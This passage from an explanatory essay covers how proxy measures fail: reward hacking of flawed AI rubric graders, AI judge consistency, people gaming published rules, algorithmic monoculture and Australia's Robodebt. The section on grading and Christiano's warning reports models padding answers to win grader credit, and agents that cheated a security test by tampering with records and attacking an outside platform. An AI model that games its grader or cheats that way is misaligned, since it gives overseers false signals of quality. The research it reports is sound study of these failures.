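| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
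| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly gave credit for only 10 per cent of all criteria on ordinary medical answers. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credits in medicine were wrong. A normal accuracy check would have badly understated the problem, because it tests the grader on answers that nobody has optimised to get high scores from it.

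The grader's 53,447 wrong credits came from three ordinary kinds of mistake, each accounting for about a third of the cases. It accepted an answer that covered only part of a criterion, read something into the answer that wasn't stated, or accepted a statement that was only close to the one required. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

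A separate medical test, HealthBench, confirmed that quality had suffered. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

The strong grader did not remove all the error, because the rubrics were also imperfect. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. When a rubric mostly lists things to include, an answer gains points for including them even if it also adds errors and padding. A more accurate grader cannot close this gap, which is the same kind of proxy error as using cost to measure medical need.

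All these judges were AI models, so they may share blind spots, but the panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The wrong credits grew in the same way when the researchers trained models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall with a fixed rubric. The gap between the training grader's score and a separate judge's score widened from 29 to as much as 44 per cent on a hard version of HealthBench. On a set of research questions, the separate judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the training score kept improving. If the training grader were too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would rise and fall together. The paper acknowledges that this test cannot rule out changes in the separate judge's own errors as the model changes.

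### How far the gaming might go

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks this tendency could become catastrophic. He told an audience in Toronto on 9 November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises his argument that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He cited AI agents that cheated on a security test by tampering with records and attacking an outside platform, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

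Christiano said that any number he gave would be a subjective opinion. He thought a takeover was about as likely as not if companies built AI as fast as they could, but hoped the chance was much lower in practice. Infobae notes that in September he had estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that before the lectures he had also said RLHF "will probably break down at some point".

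The AI researcher Gary Marcus is more sceptical. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he had earlier said that AI could worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that he saw no credible scenario for human extinction in the near future. He and Christiano are partly answering different questions, since a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

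The grading experiments support the first step of Christiano's argument, that training against a flawed grader teaches models to exploit its flaws. They provide much less evidence about the later steps. A model that pads a medical answer because padding earned credit is gaming its grader, but it could do this without having plans beyond the answer. The forecast depends on how more capable agents behave when they can act outside the test, and on how quickly they improve.

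### Are AI judges consistent?

Organisations also use language models to make judgements directly, such as which of two answers is better or whether a text breaks a rule. These judgements contain noise, because the models normally pick each word partly at random. Setting the *temperature* to zero makes the model always choose the most likely word, which should remove the noise, but some remains.

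Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges repeat the same comparisons ten times at temperature zero. The steadiest changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts and the least steady up to 9.7 per cent. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5 per cent overall, and about 40 per cent on the questions where its verdict ever varied. Ayyagari suspects the cause is tiny rounding differences that arise when a data centre processes many requests together, but did not test this.

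These changes had little effect on the overall results. When the main judge ranked ten models, the same models made up the top three, top five and so on in all ten runs. Changing the judge had a larger effect. On one benchmark, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges put between 18 and 29 per cent of the pairs of models in opposite orders. As with the Texas magistrates, most judges were more consistent with themselves than with one another.

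Consistency varies greatly with the model and the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older, smaller models compare each pair of good answers 50 times with random word choice switched on. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that question, and on 28 per cent of the questions more than a fifth did. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95 per cent probability. A recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 774 cases eight times each in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), and all eight verdicts agreed in 91 per cent of them. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), seven of eight models gave highly stable judgements about whether an argument was persuasive, but the eighth gave the same answer in all three runs only 58.5 per cent of the time.

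### Wording and typing mistakes

Repeating a question word for word understates the noise, because real users phrase the same question differently. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that models' answers varied more across different wordings of a question than across repeats of one wording. The share of questions a model answered correctly on all five attempts was up to 11.3 percentage points lower when each attempt used a different wording. In Yagubyan's small test, replacing the instructions with an equivalent, reworded set changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

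An organisation that uses only one model and one set of instructions will never see this variation. Its judge may look perfectly consistent, even though another equally reasonable wording would have produced different decisions. Repeated runs give some warning. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changes to the text were more likely to reverse a model's verdict on moral dilemmas where it also gave different verdicts between runs, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49.

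Random mistakes in a text can produce a consistent error in the verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added realistic typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 short texts and asked four AI judges whether each one leaned towards a stereotype. The two least affected judges changed about 1 to 2 per cent of their verdicts, and the most affected changed up to 12 per cent. Changes from "neutral" to "biased" outnumbered the reverse by as much as 120 to 1, though the imbalance was smaller in the less affected judges. Unlike the clinic's typing mistakes, these did not cancel out, so someone who used an easily affected judge to measure bias in online posts would overestimate it.

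### The same cases, judged by people

In a few studies, people and models judged the same cases, and the results depended heavily on how clear the question was. In *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), human annotators and AI judges decided whether a chatbot had refused to help with scientific misconduct. Pairs of human annotators scored between 0.85 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI judges matched the human consensus at about 0.86, and they agreed with each other at 0.94 on a larger set of responses.

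Political texts are harder to classify. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, three trained coders and 165 online workers repeat classification tasks from 14 published studies. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and the models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts that divided the coders. Clarifying vague instructions increased agreement among both models and coders. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the texts and instructions, so not every departure from a human label is a machine error.

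Models can also agree with each other far more than people do. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, compared how three AI judges and three human annotators rated the comprehensiveness of a piece of legal reasoning. Agreement was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the humans. Each AI judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human rating. The paper concludes that the AI judges were consistent but followed a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the human average was very noisy. With agreement of 0.09 between individuals, even a perfect measure of whatever the three annotators had in common would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with their average.

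The contrast is sharpest where the disagreement is about values. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. They put each case once to 25 American doctors and ten times to each of 12 language models. The doctors' agreement was only 0.24, and in 24 cases no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases. When its recommendations did vary, the variation was unrelated to how divided the doctors were.

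This looks like the opposite of what Nakamura and colleagues found, but they compared different models, while Chandak and colleagues asked the same model repeatedly. Different models also had different priorities in the medical dilemmas, mostly within the range found among the doctors. A hospital could therefore find out that a case is contentious by asking several models, but probably not by asking one model several times.

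## What happens when people respond to the rule that judges them?

Language models learn to exploit flawed graders because training rewards high scores. People who want a loan, a job or a benefit also gain from a high score, and many of them can raise theirs. Campbell's law predicts that this pressure will corrupt the measure. Computer scientists call the problem *strategic classification*, and *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes it as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule that sorts people by their *features*, the recorded facts about them. People then change their features if the gain is worth the money and effort, and the decision-maker applies the rule to the changed features. The best rule is the most accurate one after people have responded, which may not be the one that best fits past data.

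### A cut-off and the cost of reaching it

Suppose the clinic's score matches need exactly until people respond to it, and everyone who scores at least 55 gets a place. The score depends on past bills, so patients can raise it by having unneeded appointments, which costs them $50 a point. A place is worth $600 to any patient, so it is worth buying up to 12 points. Everyone who starts between 43 and 55 moves up to 55 and gets a place.

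A clinic that expects this can raise the cut-off to 67. Patients who start between 55 and 67 will then buy appointments to reach it, and those who start below 55 will not. The clinic admits exactly the people it wanted, but some of them have to buy appointments they don't need.

This solution works only if everyone faces the same cost. Suppose half the patients pay $25 a point and so will buy up to 24 points. With a cut-off of 67, these patients get in if they start at 43 or above, while the others have to start at 55 or above. A cut-off of 79 is right for the first group but shuts out patients in the second group who start between 55 and 67. No single cut-off suits both groups, so the clinic partly selects patients for how cheaply they can raise their scores. *Strategic Classification* shows how to find a nearly optimal rule for one natural class of costs. For costs in general, no known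 method finds such a rule efficiently.

### Gaming and improvement

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines *gaming* as behaviour that makes people look more eligible for a benefit than they are. Making an unneeded appointment is gaming because it changes only the proxy. *Improvement* also changes the target, as when a student studies for an exam and learns the subject.

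Some people raise their scores to correct the algorithm's mistakes, which Cofone and Strandburg do not count as gaming. If the clinic's proxy gap is 9 points, a distant patient whose need is 60 scores only 51. If she buys enough appointments to add 4 points, she gets a place she should have had anyway.

Past data cannot show whether people who change in response to a rule will be gaming it or improving. Suppose a lender finds that 90 per cent of borrowers with a savings account repay, against 70 per cent of those without one. It starts to favour applicants with accounts, so everybody opens one. If an account helps people repay, perhaps by giving them a reserve for bad months, the new account holders will repay 90 per cent of the time. If accounts don't help and careful people just tend to have them, the new holders will still repay 70 per cent of the time, and having an account will no longer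 predict repayment. The old records fit both explanations. To choose between them, the lender needs evidence of what causes repayment, such as an experiment that gives accounts to randomly chosen borrowers.

Some designers try to prevent manipulation by using only features they think are stable. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, object that this treats each behaviour as either impossible to manipulate or completely open to manipulation, when people can change most behaviours with some effort or expense.

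### Poverty scores in Colombia

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor. A formula turned their answers about matters such as schooling, housing and income into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that far more families scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and that this sharp break in the distribution appeared when the government released the formula to local officials.

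The researchers applied the same formula to ordinary household surveys, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no break. They also found signs that officials were responsible for much of the manipulation. In one municipality, records showed interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationally, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 per cent of them were below the cut-off. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were using benefits to win votes.

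Camacho and Conover estimate that about 3 million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. The estimate is rough, and it doesn't show how many of those people were undeserving, since some may have been poor in ways the formula missed. But the timing and position of the break are strong evidence of manipulation, because a recession or a better search for poor families would not produce a break exactly at 47.

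McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, found that scores in the country of Georgia also bunched at a benefit cut-off, which they attribute to manipulation by the households themselves.

### A rule that expects manipulation

Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a published rule could still predict well if its designer first measured how easily people change each behaviour. In Kenya, 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some lenders' apps do to produce credit scores. The researchers used the data to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. They also paid people to change one randomly chosen behaviour at a time.

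Their model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If a rule pays w cents per action and changing the behaviour by x actions costs ½cx² cents, the most profitable change is

x = w / c.

The estimates of c in the study's online appendix (2026) are 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. If paid one cent per action, a typical person would send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. The robust method chooses the weights that predict best after people have changed their behavior in response to them. The table gives the weights for predicting income from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper.

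| Behaviour | Standard rule (cents per action) | Robust rule (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule gives much less weight to texts sent, which are easy to change, and nearly the same weight to calls.

The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Only some participants saw the formula. Revealing it made predictions 23 per cent worse under the standard rules but only 9.3 per cent worse under the robust ones. In the 2020 version, the robust rules also did at least as well as the standard ones when participants could not see the formula.

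This is good evidence that designers can anticipate gaming, but the task was unusual. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income, so the income rule had little accuracy to lose. Each challenge also lasted just a week, and people with more time might find new ways to game the rule.

### When a costly signal becomes free

The effort people put into looking good can be informative. If able applicants find it easier to write a good letter, the letter is evidence of ability even though writing it doesn't make anyone better at the job. Economists call such a letter a *costly signal*. It stops being evidence of ability if everyone can write a good one easily, as they now can with a language model.

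Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. Before language models were common, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the job helped a worker's chances as much as cutting their price by $26. Tailored applications also predicted who would finish the job, because they reflected effort. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted this. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

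Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured what happened after the same website introduced a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and the fall was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site and are harder to fake. This may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the months they studied. The simulated losses are therefore better read as an estimate of what would happen if letters became useless than as a measure of the effect so far.

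Help from AI with writing can also correct an error in how people are judged. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) describes experiments in which employers and investors judged applicants and start-up founders. Letting the applicants and founders use ChatGPT lowered the judges' accuracy by 4 to 9 per cent, but the judges became more accurate about people from non-English-speaking countries. A likely reason is that those people's English had been hiding their ability.

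### Does a human judge's unpredictability deter gaming?

People made the decisions in these studies, so using human judges does not prevent gaming. Human judges also respond to charm, coaching and personal connections, which do not affect a formula directly. The Colombian formula was fixed, and the gaming came through the people who supplied its data.

Human judges might still have the advantage of being unpredictable. Suppose a nurse at the clinic judges patients from the same records, with random errors that have a spread of 10 points, and admits those she scores at 55 or more. An extra point on the record now raises a patient's chance of a place by at most 4 percentage points, which is worth $24. A point still costs $50, so nobody buys any.

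The table compares her with other ways of deciding, if 100 patients start at each point of the scale.

| How the clinic decides | Wrong decisions | Spent on unneeded appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 55 | 1,200 | $360,000 |
| Fixed cut-off of 67 | 0 | $360,000 |
| Noisy nurse | About 800 | $0 |
| Announced lottery | 300 | $0 |

The nurse's noise deters gaming here, and she makes fewer mistakes than a fixed rule whose designer ignored gaming. But the clinic can deter gaming just as well, and make fewer mistakes, by announcing a lottery in which the chance of a place rises steadily from zero at 49 points to certainty at 61. Each extra point is worth exactly the $50 it costs, so nobody gains by buying it. The drawback is that two patients with the same score may get different answers, which is one of the main complaints about human judges.

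Noise does little to deter gaming when gaming is cheap. If a point costs $10, every patient who starts between about 14 and 68 will buy enough appointments to reach 68. Because the nurse is unpredictable, they go 13 points past her cut-off to be fairly sure of a place, and most of them spend more than they would if the cut-off were fixed at 55.

Much of a judge's noise is also predictable to people who know the judge. In the earlier example, the nurses' lasting habits accounted for 75 of the 100 points of variance. A patient who knew those habits would face a spread of only 5 points, and an extra point could be worth $48, almost what it costs to gain. Lawyers who appear before the same judge every week can learn such habits, but a defendant in court for the first time cannot, so unpredictability works best against people without coaching or connections.

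Gaming may also be easier to detect under a fixed rule. Camacho and Conover found the Colombian manipulation because it left a break at a known cut-off. An official who did favours for friends while deciding other cases inconsistently might leave no such pattern.

### Decisions that shape the next round of data

Organisations often deal with gaming by retraining the model on newer data. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study simulated this with people who could change some behaviours very easily. The standard rule had a mean squared error of 0.27 before people responded and almost 4,000 afterwards. The error fell to 626 after one round of retraining, 8.4 after two and 2.1 after 100. A rule designed from the start to allow for manipulation had an error of 1.9. Retraining eventually worked in this simulation, but the early rounds would have been disastrous in practice. Björkegren and colleagues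 warn that in other cases retraining may never settle on a stable rule.

Retraining can also entrench an error when the organisation's own decisions determine what gets recorded. *Predictive policing*, which uses crime records to forecast where police should patrol, is a standard example. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a week, and each patrol records 5 of them. The police start with six patrols in the north and four in the south, so they record 30 offences in the north and 20 in the south. If they then assign patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stays at six to four indefinitely, even though both districts have the same amount of crime. If they instead send eight of the ten patrols to whichever district has more recorded crime, they record 40 offences in the north and 10 in the south the next week. The north then appears to have four times as much crime as the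 south, which seems to confirm the forecast.

The error arises without anyone gaming the forecast, and more weeks of data only make the police more confident in it. They could correct it by dividing recorded offences by the number of patrols, which gives 5 per patrol in both districts. They could also use crimes that victims report, since these depend less on where officers are. A human commander who studied the same records could make the same mistake. But commanders who made different choices would, like the noisy recruiter in the hiring example, produce some evidence about the places the forecast neglects.

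### Should the rule be secret?

The Kenyan results partly support secrecy. When the researchers told participants only to use their phones like a high earner, the participants made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts on average, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. These averages were too uncertain to show that people reliably moved in the wrong direction, but there was no sign that they had worked out the rule. After the manipulation in Colombia, the government kept the formula for its next census secret.

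However, keeping a formula secret does not stop all manipulation. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the second Colombian census too. People can often learn about a rule from examples of whom it accepts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses this situation. People with more contacts will see more examples. The Colombian government had released the first formula to local officials, who had the means and a motive to misuse it. That case is therefore better evidence against giving a formula to the people who enter the data than against telling the public.

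Secrecy can even make a rule less accurate if the designer has already allowed for people's responses. The clinic's cut-off of 67 admits the right patients only if they know about it. If the clinic kept the cut-off secret and nobody bought appointments, it would turn away all 1,200 patients who start between 55 and 67.

Secrecy also prevents people from correcting mistakes about themselves. A defendant who learns that a risk score counts three missed court dates can point out that two of them belong to someone with the same name. Cofone and Strandburg add that organisations have their own reasons for secrecy, since it can hide bias or careless design. They do not think officials should simply be believed when they say that disclosure would lead to gaming. In their view, it is a serious risk only if four conditions hold:

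- The proxy is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change raises the score without making them more eligible.

Age and past convictions do not meet the second condition, so an organisation can disclose how it uses them with little risk. Cofone and Strandburg also recommend giving different information to different audiences. For example, an auditor could see the whole formula, while the public could see its error rates for each group.

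They argue that people cannot game the designer's choice of objective, because they don't control it. But knowing the objective may still help them game the inputs. If the clinic announced that it predicts cost, patients would learn that higher bills help. Outsiders would also learn that the clinic is using cost in place of need, and they could ask whom that leaves out. The clinic could tell the public what it predicts and still limit gaming by giving less weight to optional appointments, as the Kenyan researchers did with texts.

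## Is one repeated error worse than many scattered ones?

Two systems can have the same average error and spread it differently among people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants, and every applicant applies to all ten. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same algorithm, that chance is one in five.

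| Wrongful rejections | Ten independent employers | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% of good applicants | 80% |
| One to nine | 89% | 0% |
| All ten | 0.00001% | 20% |
| Average per applicant | 2 | 2 |

Mean squared error is the same in both cases, and with the shared algorithm most applicants are never wrongly rejected. But Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, point out that the difference between no job offers and one usually matters much more than the difference between one and two. By that standard, independent errors are far better for good applicants.

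But scattered errors also give people who ought to fail more chances to pass. If ten hospitals each wrongly accept 20 per cent of dangerous surgeons, and their errors are independent, 89 per cent of those surgeons will get at least one job offer. If the hospitals share an algorithm with the same error rate, only 20 per cent will. Scattered errors are therefore better when a single acceptance does a lot of good, but worse when it does a lot of harm.

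### How often do systems fail the same people?

In practice, errors are seldom independent. Toups and colleagues used an audit of commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven datasets of faces, speech and text. On one set of speech recordings, three services had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9 per cent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes the ratio of the second rate to the first as a measure of how far systems fail the same people. The ratio was nearly 5 for these recordings and above 1 on all eleven datasets.

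Shared technology is only one possible cause, since some cases may be hard for everyone to judge correctly. Toups and colleagues could roughly reproduce their results by assuming that about a quarter of cases were 3.5 times as hard as average. For the ten employers, this would mean an error rate of 70 per cent on a quarter of good applicants and about 3 per cent on the rest. All ten would then reject about one good applicant in 140, even if they shared no software or data.

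People's errors overlap too. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same mistakes more often, relative to chance, than two computer models did. However, the models' joint failures were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin, for whom they were 8.2 percentage points more common than if the models had erred independently. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

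Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

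The researchers then had 20 models rate real résumés and simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so these figures do not measure wrongful exclusion.

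Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, came closer to separating error from justified agreement. They gave ten recent open models a vacancy and two candidates, and varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other candidate more than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin flip, this would happen about 1 per cent of the time. It happened 5.6 per cent of the time with the base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3 per cent after the further training that turns them into assistants.

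Most of this increase seems to come from better agreement about qualifications, which an employer would want. But exclusion was also more common for older candidates, at 20.1 per cent against 14.5 per cent for younger ones. Because each candidate appeared in both an older and a younger version, qualifications cannot explain that difference. The further training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older people, so an applicant who then applied to a firm using a different model would often meet the same bias.

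### When a better tool leaves every firm worse off

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a shock of this kind. In its model, two firms each rank candidates using either their own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

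Suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two weak, and each firm wants only to hire the strong one. A human evaluator ranks the strong candidate first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. When either gets it wrong, the strong candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

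| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5 per cent chance of getting the strong candidate, compared with 44 per cent if both had kept their evaluators.

The loss comes from the second hire. If the first firm's evaluator overlooks the strong candidate, a second, independent evaluator has a 70 per cent chance of preferring that candidate to the remaining weak one. If a shared algorithm doesn't rank the strong candidate first, the second firm uses the same faulty ranking and has only a 50 per cent chance of hiring that candidate. In this example, sharing the algorithm is better for both firms if it ranks the strong candidate first more than 76 per cent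 of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms would choose to adopt an algorithm that leaves them worse off.

Raghavan has since argued that the danger is limited. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a proof that when firms choose their methods freely, the best achievable total is at most twice the total they reach, and usually much closer to it. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use its own evaluator. One of them then hires the strong candidate 91 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent when both use the algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. *Strategic Hiring under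 Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that results can improve greatly when firms use a shared algorithm's output strategically instead of following its recommendations.

A shared algorithm can also pool the information that separate ones would have used. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates. Hires were worst when all firms shared a single estimate, better when each firm used its own, and best when all firms shared the average of those separate estimates. They doubt whether averaging is practical, because somebody would have to collect every firm's data and rebuild every firm's model.

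They find a different objection more compelling: a shared system may stop learning. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, a run of bad luck could lead them all to abandon the better option for good. Groups with separate records identified the better option more often because some of them kept trying it. An algorithm benefits in the same way from a noisy recruiter's accidental choices.

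### Is the wrong in the arbitrariness or the exclusion?

These models measure the quality of the people hired, but a rejected applicant may have a complaint even if the firms do well. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask what that complaint is. They define an arbitrary decision as one that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, such as an employer's choice to interview only people with purple shoelaces. The employer may be foolish, but they argue that this does not wrong the applicants, because an employer has no duty to them to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Racial discrimination does wrong them, but for other reasons.)

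Creel and Hellman think an error matters more when many employers use the same rule, because a person the rule misjudges may lose access to a whole area of life, such as employment or credit. They argue that a harm on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even an accurate rule may not be sufficiently justified if its only merit is that it makes money for the firms. They note that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screener, HireVue, and that firms with different algorithms can still exclude the same people if they train those algorithms on the same data.

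They therefore want to spread the errors across more people, even if the number of errors stays the same. Often several models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose ten applicants are qualified, and one model wrongly rejects only Alice while another wrongly rejects only Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If each of ten employers picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all ten reject her is one in 1,024. The employers lose nothing, because the models are equally accurate. But this depends on the models making different errors, and in Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms that picked their language models at random still left a fifth of applicants without an interview.

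Hedden and Raghavan reply that the argument overlooks how hiring works. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be out of work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, since the runner-up for one job may be the first choice among those left for the next. Kim and colleagues found that a shared model helped the applicants who were hired, because the same people got offers from every firm and could take the job they liked best. With a shared model, applicants also gained less from applying to many firms. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

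This is a good reply about jobs, at least when the number of vacancies is fixed. It is weaker for loans, where a bank can usually approve everyone it considers safe, and for medical diagnosis, where diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent another from being diagnosed correctly. In those cases the one-in-five figure from the opening example still applies. Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared bias affects who is left without one, as the results for older candidates suggest.

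Courts are a harder test for Creel and Hellman's view, because arbitrariness in court seems unjust in itself. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, report that New York's most lenient fifth of bail judges released defendants nearly 25 percentage points more often than the strictest fifth. They also cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. One judge they quote called it "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" that a sentence should depend largely on which judge hears the case.

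Creel and Hellman exempt criminal justice from their argument, because courts owe defendants accuracy in a way that employers do not owe applicants. A defendant also has only one judge at a bail hearing, whereas a rejected job applicant can try nine more employers. If judges wrongly jail 20 per cent of low-risk defendants, each such defendant has a one-in-five chance of jail whether the judges' errors are independent or identical. Scattering the errors does not lower that chance, and it means that the court treats similar people differently. Picking a model at random for each defendant would have the same fault.

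In court, a repeated error matters more for a defendant who is arrested more than once. If a score wrongly marks a man as dangerous, he may go to jail after every arrest, while different judges would probably release him sometimes. But Creel and Hellman's argument does not refute the case for consistency at a single hearing. Their argument is strongest where a person has several independent chances and needs only one to succeed.

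### Robodebt

Welfare claimants usually deal with only one agency, so they cannot escape its errors by applying elsewhere. In Australia, the Department of Human Services developed an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (APRA, 2024), the Australian banking regulator's summary of the official inquiry, explains that the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*. A person's entitlement depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

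Under simplified, invented rules, a worker can claim a benefit of $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives 13 × $500 = $6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in all.

Averaging turns this into $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. Her benefit on that income would have been $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50. The calculation therefore gives an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, or a total debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

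Every figure used in this calculation was correct, and so was her average income. The target was her income in the fortnights when she claimed, and the proxy was her average over the year. The two are the same for someone with steady earnings, so the proxy gap affected people with irregular work. Payslips or bank statements for those fortnights would have closed the gap, but more tax records would not have, because they would also have been annual.

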